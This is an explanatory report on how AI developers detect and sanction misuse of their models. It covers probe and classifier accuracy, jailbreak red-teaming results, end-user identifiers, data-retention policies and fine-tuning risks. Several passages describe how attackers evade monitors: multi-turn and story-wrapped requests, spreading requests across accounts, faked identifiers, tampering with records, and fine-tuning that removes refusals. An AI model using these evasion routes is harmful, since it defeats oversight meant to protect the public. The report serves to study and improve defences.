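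Averaging scores across all tokens works poorly on long prompts. When Kramár and colleagues placed harmful requests among whole repositories of computer code, the simple probe missed 99 per cent of them, because the average included thousands of harmless tokens and only a few harmful ones. One probe that used the highest-scoring token instead missed none of the hidden attacks, but it flagged 44 per cent of harmless long prompts, since some token in a very long text is likely to score high by chance. The researchers then settled on a probe that takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages. It missed 3 per cent of the hidden attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of the harmless long prompts. A different probe trained directly on long prompts gave a similar overall result, but took 22 times the resources to train.

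Anthropic's probe has to judge an answer before the model has finished it, which makes training harder because the training labels show only whether a whole exchange is harmful. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph about viruses and only one goes on to something dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards giving that paragraph a 50 per cent chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not stop an answer. Probes trained with both changes let fewer attacks through than those trained with only one.

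### How well they work

The performance figures here come from the developers' own tests, except where outside testers are named. Kramár and colleagues tested detectors on requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to identify because defenders ask very similar questions. They compared their chosen probe with the simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model used as a reviewer. In the table, a jailbreak is a prompting trick that gets around a model's safeguards.

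| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chosen probe | Averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Long harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Harmless security conversations wrongly flagged | 19.7% | 11.5% | 8.2% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
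| Attacks in long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Attacks built up over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

The chosen probe does as well as a full language model on short attacks and better on long prompts and known jailbreaks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It does much worse when an attacker works up to a request over several turns or wraps it in a story, as a patient attacker would. Both detectors also flag a good share of legitimate security questions, which someone like Marta would notice.

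Google's researchers also combined these results into one error rate, 2.6 per cent for the probe and 2.0 per cent for Flash. This rate counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and the company wants almost never to bother an ordinary user. It therefore doesn't mean that the systems catch 97 or 98 per cent of attacks. The researchers used the same weights to set each probe's threshold, so a company that cared more about missed attacks would set it lower and flag more innocent people.

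Using both detectors worked better than using either alone. When the probe passed its uncertain cases, about 8 per cent of the total, to Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone. The researchers also report that a combination of this kind can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of uncertainty overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since started using probes on Gemini to detect cyberattacks, although its researchers acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. The researchers tested only prompts, not answers.

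Anthropic also found that a probe and a separate classifier make different mistakes. Its final score gives the two almost equal weight. To find weaknesses, the company had people try to get dangerous answers to eight questions. It counted an attack as a serious breach if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, older system = 100 | Serious breaches found | Share of real traffic refused |
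|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and hard to dispute. The gain in security over the two middle systems is much less certain, because the breach counts are too small to compare one with two or five, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between rounds. The final system's refusal rate was far below the 0.38 per cent that Anthropic reported for its original classifiers in 2025, but higher than those of the two middle systems.

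Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. Testers in Anthropic's bounty programme, who are paid for the weaknesses they find, had also found none for the system with two classifiers, but experts outside the programme later found one using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system's result is therefore encouraging but not conclusive.

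OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a two-part biology monitor that scans users' messages, tool calls and final answers in all traffic to GPT-5's reasoning model and its smaller version. The first part, a topic filter, had a recall of 96 per cent and a precision of 74 per cent. The second part, a separate reasoning model, had a recall of 84 per cent and a precision of 65 per cent. These figures come from OpenAI's tests on an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, which it did not repeat for GPT-5.

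The filter's misses matter most, since the 4 per cent of biology conversations that it misclassified would never have reached the reviewer. The reviewer was tested on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that had got past a previous version, so it may do better on ordinary attempts. Its precision would also differ in real traffic, where harmful requests make up a far smaller share than in the test. OpenAI favoured recall and accepted that the monitor would sometimes block legitimate work.

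Outsiders also attacked the GPT-5 system. Participants in an online testing arena run by Gray Swan made more than 28,000 attempts and submitted 277 successful jailbreaks of the model. OpenAI checked 60 examples and found that its monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were not harmful. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found a possible route past every layer in 80 hours, but that route produced poor answers. The UK AI Security Institute, which had seen details of the monitor's design that attackers would not have, found one jailbreak that got past everything. OpenAI was patching that jailbreak when it published the results. It argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off so many flags that OpenAI would have banned them first.

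### Adding up the flags

OpenAI's argument depends on a person or system counting each user's flags. One flag is weak evidence against Priya, who may have phrased a question badly, but twelve in an evening for slightly reworded versions of the same request suggest that she is testing what she can get away with. According to OpenAI, people trying to misuse GPT-5 for biological harm would most likely have to probe it persistently over weeks or months. Participants in the Gray Swan tests were blocked every four messages on average.

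Developers therefore monitor conversations and the people behind them separately. In its system card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, OpenAI lists a conversation monitor and enforcement against individual actors as separate cyber safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, also proposes restricting users who often trigger monitors. OpenAI's documentation describes sanctions for customers who reach high levels of risk "repeatedly", but specifies neither the level nor the number of times. Publishing these thresholds would help honest customers, but it would also show attackers how much they could do before being sanctioned.

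A running total works only if the developer can tell whose flags to add together. If Priya splits her attempts evenly across three customers' products, each customer's account shows only a third of them. OpenAI takes measures against people who return through other accounts, but it doesn't describe those measures. It also acknowledges that someone could collect harmless-looking pieces across several sessions and combine them later. OpenAI considers the risk low because novices gained no significant help in a test of its safeguards, but that result doesn't show what an expert could do.

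### Finding patterns across conversations

Some misuse can't be seen in any single conversation. In October 2024 Anthropic launched computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. Opening a website, filling in a form and clicking "send" are harmless in themselves, but a spammer may repeat them thousands of times. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, tests before the launch showed that the feature could help people produce and distribute spam. The company prepared new detection methods and a way to disable the feature for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

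One of its methods is hierarchical summarisation. A model summarises each session, then summarises many of those summaries, so a reviewer can start with the overall pattern and open individual sessions where something looks wrong. For example, one sign-up form might look normal to a reviewer, but the combined summary might show that an account had filled in 400 of them under different names. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues present the method as promising but early research.

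Anthropic's Clio looks for patterns among many users without showing an analyst their conversations. A model first extracts a few features from each conversation, such as its topic and the user's task (*Clio*, 2024). For one of these features, the system turns each conversation's description into numbers, so that similar descriptions end up close together, and groups nearby ones into clusters. It then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can move from a broad heading such as writing assistance to a narrow one such as help with a dark comedy. The analyst can also sort the clusters by language or conversation length.

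Several layers protect privacy. The model that extracts the features is instructed to leave out personal details, and the system drops clusters with few conversations or users (for example, fewer than 50 conversations). Another model then grades each cluster's summary from 1 (names people or places) to 5 (contains only general information). These layers reduce the privacy risk but don't remove it, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might still extract private information from the results.

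These protections also limit what Clio can find. It would probably miss a lone student planning to poison somebody, because it drops small clusters. But if hundreds of users across many products ask for variations on the same fake bank message, their requests may form a cluster that no list of forbidden words would have revealed. Clio is therefore useful for discovering types of abuse that nobody had thought to look for, and the developer can then build classifiers for them.

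### Stopping an answer or finding a pattern later

Whether a developer should act immediately depends on how much harm one answer can do. If Pennyfield's tutor gave someone working instructions for a dangerous pathogen, banning the account next week would not take them back. For this kind of harm, the developer has to check the answer before or while the user receives it. It can withhold the text until the check is complete, which slows honest users down. Or it can check the text as it is generated and stop if it finds a problem, but the user may already have read the beginning. OpenAI has reserved the option to do either with GPT-5.

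Spam, fraud and fake accounts do most of their damage through volume. A single phishing email may look exactly like a real notice from a bank, so a real-time filter strict enough to block it would also block real notices. The developer can wait until an account has produced a few hundred such emails and then act with much better evidence, although the first victims will already have received theirs. The developer can also wait for more evidence about a person who seeks dangerous biological information over several weeks, provided that the real-time filter stops the worst answers in the meantime.

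A late check is riskier when the model can use tools. If Marta's security software can change a live system through the model, a check that runs alongside the model may finish after the change. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a different monitor that checks whether agents are following their users' instructions, warns customers that stopping a request does not undo actions the agent has already taken.

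### Telling end users apart

To act against Priya without cutting off every school that uses Pennyfield, the developer has to know which requests are hers. OpenAI's safety identifier makes this possible. Pennyfield hashes her username or email address, turning it into a string of characters that is always the same for the same input and is hard to reverse. It attaches this string to each of her requests. OpenAI can then see that one person sent all twelve flagged questions, and Pennyfield can look up the string in its own records to find that the person is Priya. With a plain hash, anyone who has a list of the school's email addresses could hash them all and look for a match. Pennyfield can prevent that by mixing in a secret value before hashing.

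If Pennyfield lets visitors try the tutor without logging in, it can send a code for the session instead. OpenAI can then stop that session, but the same visitor can open another. The identifier also doesn't carry over between OpenAI's APIs. A customer that sends it with text requests has to send it again with image requests and at the start of each live voice session, or OpenAI can't connect them.

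OpenAI introduced the safety identifier field with GPT-5 in August 2025, and OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* describes it as the successor to an older field called "user". Customers who use several developers' models may connect through a gateway, a service that passes their requests to the developers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how its gateway can send OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta an identifier for the end user behind a request.

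The identifier is optional, but at the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI planned to recommend it to customers whose traffic repeatedly included requests for harmful biological information, and warned that it might revoke their access if they declined. Other customers also have a reason to use it, because without identifiers Pennyfield can lose its access over a single pupil's behaviour.

### Errors, warnings and blocks

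OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that when an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI first returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the whole organisation's access to the model. Pennyfield would have about a week to find the pupil responsible. Without identifiers, OpenAI can't tell Pennyfield which pupil it was, so Pennyfield would have to search its own records.

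If Pennyfield does send identifiers, OpenAI can start with Priya alone. Answers normally stream, which means they appear a few words at a time. When OpenAI suspects a particular user, it may hold back the whole answer while it runs further checks. If the answer passes, it starts to appear, and an honest pupil sees a slower response. If it doesn't pass, the user sees none of it. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice about such a check doesn't mean the user has broken any rule.

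When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier completely. Every later request with that identifier returns an error, and OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, which is harsh on anyone flagged by mistake. Pennyfield could give Priya a new identifier and let her continue, but it could do the same for a pupil who was trying to make a weapon, and OpenAI asks customers to keep blocked users from opening new accounts. The block's effectiveness therefore depends on the customer's sign-up process. If a pupil can quickly register again with another email address, OpenAI will see a new person with no flags.

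Suspicious cyber activity leads to slightly different sanctions. If an organisation sends no user identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access for the whole organisation. If it does send them, OpenAI may restrict only the user involved, after human review and warnings. Customers with a zero data retention agreement face the same restrictions, and OpenAI may also block their individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to restore access before "the 7-day period" ends. The seven days here seem to be the length of the restriction, whereas in the warning email they are the time allowed to fix the problem.

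OpenAI describes a warning as a chance to change course, and its *Why did I receive a warning about my account* says further violations can lead to permanent deactivation. Changing course is difficult for someone who doesn't know what they did wrong. In the forum thread *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer who used OpenAI's coding tool for ordinary business software complained that neither the warning nor the reply to an appeal identified the prompt or the rule at issue. This is one person's account, and OpenAI has some reason to be vague with people who may be trying to find the limit of what it allows. But a company like Pennyfield could do more about a misbehaving pupil if it knew what the pupil had asked.

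All of this assumes that the customer is honest. A customer seeking dangerous answers for itself could invent a new end user for each request, so that no identifier collected more than one flag, or blame one who doesn't exist. OpenAI says it can be hard to tell whether a customer or one of its end users is behind a harmful request. It looks for signs that a customer is trying to get around its safeguards, and can respond by withholding answers, reviewing the account by hand or suspending it.

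## What records the developer keeps, and who holds them

A classifier can judge a single request without storing it, but the developer needs records of earlier requests to notice that one person's questions over several days belong to a single plan. By August 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had concluded that their most capable models needed monitoring across requests. The dispute that year was mostly about who should hold the records.

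### What a developer loses when it stores nothing

Suppose a thief has copied Pennyfield's API key. On Monday he asks about known weaknesses in a hospital's booking software. On Wednesday he asks how remote-access tools work, and on Friday he asks what activity security products usually detect. A student on a security course might ask any one of these questions, but together they look like preparation for a break-in. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters a similar example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

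If the developer keeps the text for a month, a program can compare the three questions. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer discards each question after answering it, so it judges Friday's question as if it were the thief's first. The real-time classifiers still run and may well stop him if he asks for a working exploit, but the developer can no longer connect requests that each looked harmless enough to pass.

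OpenAI still keeps some information about ZDR customers' requests. It checks each request automatically, and when it finds a risk it receives a signal about the type of activity, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). This lets it restrict these customers without storing what they wrote, but its staff can't go back to the text to see whether a flag was right. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report such material.

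Signals like these are enough to catch a clumsy attacker. For example, someone using best-of-N jailbreaking sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work, and some of the failed attempts will probably trigger a classifier. But an espionage campaign made up of ordinary-looking steps may not trigger any classifier.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its most capable models on 9 June 2026, when it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days and then deleted automatically, unless the company's systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. The policy applies to models that Anthropic considers capable enough to need it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed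 six by late November, all versions of Fable or Mythos.

The rule applies on every platform, including other companies' clouds. A customer that buys directly from Anthropic can turn on storage for one workspace and keep zero data retention in its others. AWS's *Data retention* explains that on Amazon's Bedrock, a customer whose account is set to zero retention gets an error if it calls a model that requires storage. Anthropic's staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access.

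Anthropic justifies the rule by arguing that the worst attacks now spread over many requests, sessions and accounts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent assigned attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Stolen API keys are another good reason to keep records, because a thief's requests may look ordinary one at a time, and the developer can recognise them only by comparing them with the real customer's usual activity. Records also let a developer that discovers a new jailbreak search for people who had already used it.

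In a risk report that Axios quoted, Anthropic also predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. It imposed the rule anyway, so it probably believes in it. But although Anthropic said that detection requires storage "for a meaningful period of time", it never argued that the period had to be 30 days, as Help Net Security pointed out in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic also didn't say in its September announcement how many attacks the stored records had exposed, so outsiders can't judge how much a month of storage adds to the real-time checks.

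### Why customers objected

The change was most abrupt for customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, because Bedrock had not previously passed their text to Anthropic. Many had approved Bedrock in legal and security reviews on that basis, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). To use Fable 5, they now had to accept a setting that sent their text to Anthropic to be kept for 30 days, during which people might review it. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that this defeated the purpose of Bedrock, which was to be a neutral party between companies and model developers.

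The way AWS launched the setting made things worse. AWS released it at the same minute as the models and gave security teams no advance notice. Companies could block it across their whole organisation, but the instructions were in a subsection of the documentation that AWS did not announce. A company that monitored its ordinary Bedrock logs wouldn't have noticed an employee switching the setting on, because AWS recorded the change under a different service name.

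The rule created a legal problem for some customers. InfoQ quotes a commenter whose company held health data, which American law did not let it share without a contract called a business associate agreement. The company had one with AWS but not with Anthropic. Banks and law firms work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or unpublished financial information. They also have to notify their own customers and change contracts whenever another company stores their data. European companies worried about the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies. They were already exposed through AWS, which is also American, but Anthropic would become a second company the authorities could ask for their data. A German user called the change a deal breaker.

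A deeper objection than the paperwork is that many of the secrets in these prompts belong to patients, clients or pupils, who have no contract with the developer and have not agreed to let it store anything. Not keeping the records would remove the risk that someone steals, subpoenas or misreads them. A tamper-proof log records which reviewer opened a conversation, but it doesn't prevent theft or disclosure under a court order. Since very few customers are attackers, nearly everything stored comes from people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's promise not to train its models on business customers' data without permission is valuable, but it doesn't address the risks of storing that data.

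Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that the company's customers generally understood the security argument and that many already monitored their own staff for misconduct. The customers objected mainly to outsiders holding and reading the text.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that it said could find patterns across requests without giving its staff access to the text. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers.

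In one version, the customer's prompts and the model's answers stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the text, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. In both versions, automated systems examine related requests together. If they find a risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the risk's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer can investigate in its own records and, if it wants to appeal, choose to share the relevant text.

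This promise covers OpenAI's employees, not its software, because a program has to read text to judge it. Confirming that the software passes on only a category and a severity would require technical detail, which OpenAI had not yet published, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, thought OpenAI's design for detecting misuse without retaining enterprise data was entirely feasible but hard to verify, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He said OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about evidence. In his account, Anthropic wanted to keep enough of the text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case records and the developer to keep the alert. He also warned that zero data retention (ZDR) shifts the work of investigation to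 the customer but doesn't reduce it.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's preview, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic's technical staff wrote on X that Anthropic was working with more than 100 customers on a system that would keep data on the customers' own infrastructure. He said the two developers had arrived at "the same solution", The Stack reported. Anthropic announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. The customers who helped design it included every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security fairly called these customers a self-selected group of large buyers, and EFS suits companies that already have a security department.

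Under EFS, the real-time safeguards still check each request. Anthropic or the cloud company then transfers the prompt and answer to storage in the customer's own cloud account and deletes its temporary copy. The customer sets the access rules and holds the encryption keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the customer must still keep the text for 30 days. Anthropic's monitoring software runs occasional 15-minute scans of the stored text, looking for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended.

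When the software flags transcripts, it creates a report called a Safety Case. The report lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the transcripts' ID numbers, but contains no prompts or answers. In *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes how the customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. On Anthropic's own platform, the team has seven calendar days to respond. Anthropic also gets an alert, but it can't open the transcripts.

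| | Anthropic's default for covered models | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic or the cloud company | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| Who runs the detector | Anthropic or the cloud company | OpenAI | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Bedrock and Google Cloud |
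| Who sees an alert | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | The customer; Anthropic sees an alert without the text |
| Who can read flagged text | Approved reviewers at Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer's reviewers |
| Who decides what to do | Anthropic or the cloud company | OpenAI decides on sanctions; the customer investigates and can appeal | The customer decides how to respond, but Anthropic's usage policy still applies |

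Both designs give innocent customers more privacy but make it harder for them to clear their names. Under the June rule, an Anthropic reviewer could open a flagged conversation, see that Marta was testing Pennyfield's own servers and close the case. Under the newer designs, Pennyfield itself has to review the conversation and persuade the developer that it did so properly. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for the storage and need someone to handle the alerts.

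### What had launched by December 2026

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. It works on Bedrock, Google Cloud, Anthropic's own platform and the version of that platform that AWS sells. Support for Microsoft Foundry, which the September announcement included, was still to come. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had tested the system privately.

On Anthropic's platform, the beta covers requests through the main Messages API, but not uploaded files, results from batches of requests, the containers in which Claude runs code, or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic hosts. Omitting the agent sessions seems particularly awkward, since long agent tasks were one of the main reasons for monitoring across requests. EFS also excludes workspaces set up for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, although concerns about health data were among the first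 objections to the June rule.

In the meantime, Anthropic temporarily let eligible customers use its Fable models with ZDR. The offer covers a company's own internal applications, so Marta's security work might qualify, but Owen's science tutor would not unless Pennyfield agreed separate terms with Anthropic. Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse, and AWS planned to end it on Bedrock on 31 December 2026. While the arrangement lasts, Anthropic is giving up monitoring eligible customers across requests, which it described as essential in August. That is a real concession to commercial pressure, though the risk is presumably smaller with a large bank than with an unknown start-up.

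OpenAI had planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing in September and publish a technical paper at the same time. It is unclear whether the system had reached customers beyond the early testers by December. Metz reported in late November that OpenAI was offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its most advanced models to eligible customers. OpenAI was also running early tests of private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while the model was processing them. OpenAI would then have to run its checks on individual requests inside the same sealed system, or lose those checks as well.

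### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Customer-held records work well when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses Pennyfield's API key, Pennyfield wants to know, and it can find out faster than the developer whether any of its staff sent the requests. The same is true if one employee misuses the company's account, because Pennyfield knows who was logged in and what they were supposed to be doing.

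Suppose instead that Pennyfield's directors are criminals and the tutoring app is a front. The Safety Case now goes to a security team that works for them. The team learns from it which transcripts the software flagged and in which category, and this could help the directors change their methods. The team has up to a week to reply, and it can report that Marta was carrying out an authorised test. Anthropic can't open the transcripts to check. OpenAI would face the same problem, since its customers share text only if they choose to.

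The directors might also interfere with the records. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the safety records are in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. This should make it harder to edit out one damaging conversation, but it may not stop somebody who controls both the storage and the keys from deleting everything or locking the software out. The design is therefore much stronger if the software detects missing records and treats any gap as a warning.

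The real-time classifiers still stop the most dangerous answers, whoever holds the records. The developer can also suspend a customer because of an alert, or make access depend on a satisfactory explanation. But if it relies on alerts alone, it will suspend some honest customers by mistake, and their best defence will be to hand over the text they had tried to keep private.

Neither design is open to everyone, which limits the risk. A large bank has regulators, auditors and a reputation to lose, and is unlikely to be a front for a gang. The checks before access described earlier matter more under these designs, because the developer is deciding at the start whom to trust with the evidence. This seems a reasonable trade-off for the banks and hospitals that asked for these systems, but it would be a poor one if extended to any company with a payment card and a registration number.

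Even when customers are honest, a scan of one company's storage also can't connect requests that a thief has spread across several companies' accounts. The developer could compare alerts from different customers, but would still miss links between requests too mild to trigger an alert. Anthropic justified its June rule partly by citing misuse spread across accounts, which is easier to find with central storage when the accounts belong to different companies.

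### Records held by a cloud company

A cloud company can hold the records instead, out of reach of both a dishonest customer and the developer. AWS had moved to this arrangement by early November, reversing what it did in June. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days and analyses it automatically, except for customers with temporary ZDR. AWS staff may review flagged text, but AWS does not share the stored text with the model's developer. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS stores only traffic flagged by a classifier, and eligible customers can ask it to store none.

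If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the customer to ask how they are using the model, and it may suspend a customer that doesn't answer. AWS can open the flagged Fable conversations when it judges the reply. OpenAI and Anthropic would need the customer's help to do this under their newer designs.

However, AWS probably knows less than Anthropic about how people attack Claude, and Anthropic can't study a new jailbreak in text it never receives. Like the developers, AWS also earns money from the customers it polices. Storing the text with AWS doesn't settle every European objection either, because when a customer lets Bedrock process requests in other regions, AWS stores the text in the region that handled the request, which may not be the one the customer's lawyers expected.

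With EFS on Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays within its environment, but the customer holds the stored text and the keys. This is better for privacy, but it again means relying on a customer who may be dishonest.

### Government and classified work

A government can require more secrecy than a bank can. In a classified deployment, the model runs on a restricted network and only people with security clearance may see the traffic. The developer's ordinary reviewers can't open a flagged conversation, and even an alert may have to stay inside the network. The developer can supply a model that refuses certain requests and classifiers to run alongside it, but someone with clearance has to operate and update them, and needs permission to report what the classifiers flag. Microsoft was similarly limited in what it could see when it reviewed its services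 to an Israeli military customer.

Early in 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, fell out over the terms on which the department could use Claude. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the department for classified work. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safeguards and keep security-cleared staff involved.

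OpenAI's arrangement should give it more evidence than a signed promise would, since cleared staff and working classifiers can at least examine requests. But neither company's restrictions are easy to check from the text alone. If an analyst asks a model to find links among 10,000 phone records, the request may look the same whether the records belong to foreign soldiers or to ordinary Americans, and the legal authority for collecting them is probably in a document that the model never receives. To check a restriction on weapons, the developer would need to know whether a person approved a strike after the model answered, and that decision takes place outside the API.

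A cleared employee who noticed a breach might not be allowed to describe it to uncleared managers. The company could then have a contractual right to end the agreement while the people who could exercise it had no way of learning that they should.

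## Reviewing customers who fine-tune a model

So far, Pennyfield has only sent requests to a model that the developer trained and tested. Fine-tuning lets Pennyfield change the model. In supervised fine-tuning, a customer uploads example questions with the answers it wants, and the developer trains an existing model further until it gives similar answers. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50.

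Suppose Pennyfield wants its tutor to comment on pupils' work the way one exam board's markers would. It collects 3,000 pupils' answers with teachers' comments and uploads them. Nothing in the file is dangerous, but the developer still has to check the fine-tuned model, because it may behave differently from the model that went through safety tests.

### Why approval of the original model doesn't carry over

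Fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Training on ten openly harmful examples was enough to make both models answer most harmful requests, and it cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's API. None of the examples covered making bombs or writing malware, yet the models became more willing to help with both. The researchers concluded that the training had removed the safeguards rather than added new harmful behaviour.

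Harmless-looking data can also produce a harmful model, even if the customer doesn't intend it. The same researchers trained the models on popular, harmless datasets, and the models again answered more harmful requests than before, though the effect was smaller. Pennyfield's file could plausibly have a similar effect. In all 3,000 examples a pupil asks for help and gets it, so the new model may become a little more willing to help with anything, including Owen's question about bleach.

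Those experiments used old models, and their exact results may not apply to newer ones. But in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make eight harmful models from models up to GPT-4.1, and all eight got past the existing defences.

Stanford HAI argues that fine-tuning through an API brings the risks of a closed model much closer to those of a model whose weights anyone can download. But a developer that hosts the fine-tuned model can still test it, monitor its traffic and switch it off.

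### The customer and its purpose

The developer can begin with the checks it makes on any customer, but for fine-tuning it also needs to know what the new model is for. If Pennyfield has said it wants a model that writes comments in the style of an exam board, a reviewer who finds 200 examples about network intrusion in the file has reason to ask about them. Without a stated purpose, the reviewer might think the examples came from a security company with a legitimate use for them.

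OpenAI's self-service form doesn't collect this. According to OpenAI's guide, a customer must specify a base model, a training file and a method to start a job. OpenAI may know something about Pennyfield's business from its account, but the guide doesn't mention a step where Pennyfield explains this particular job.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, leaves some of the control to the customer. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* explains that ordinary users in a customer's organisation may train a model, but only someone with the owner role may deploy it (put it into service). A junior developer at Pennyfield could therefore experiment without exposing pupils to the result. This protects an honest company against its own mistakes, but it doesn't stop a dishonest company, which can make anyone an owner.

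### The training data

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how the company screens training files for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Before training starts, software checks the file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any of these above a set level of severity, the job fails. Microsoft tells the customer which categories were responsible and doesn't charge for the job. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have negotiated different content filters for ordinary use.

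Screening takes little effort and stops the crudest attempts, such as a file full of abuse. It also helps honest customers who scraped examples from the web without reading them all. But it can miss a harmful file whose individual examples look innocent. The four categories also leave out hacking and biological weapons, so an example containing a working exploit wouldn't obviously belong in any of them.

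OpenAI screens files too, and some customers have found its decisions confusing. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a file as unsafe for GPT-4.1, its smaller versions and every GPT-4o model. According to the error message, either too many examples broke OpenAI's usage policies or the file was meant to produce outputs that did. The message didn't identify any of the examples at fault.

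The customer had already run the file through OpenAI's own moderation model, which flagged nothing even with the threshold set as low as 0.001. OpenAI had also accepted the same data for fine-tuning GPT-3.5. Another customer in the thread complained of spending time and money on a dataset that OpenAI blocked a month later.

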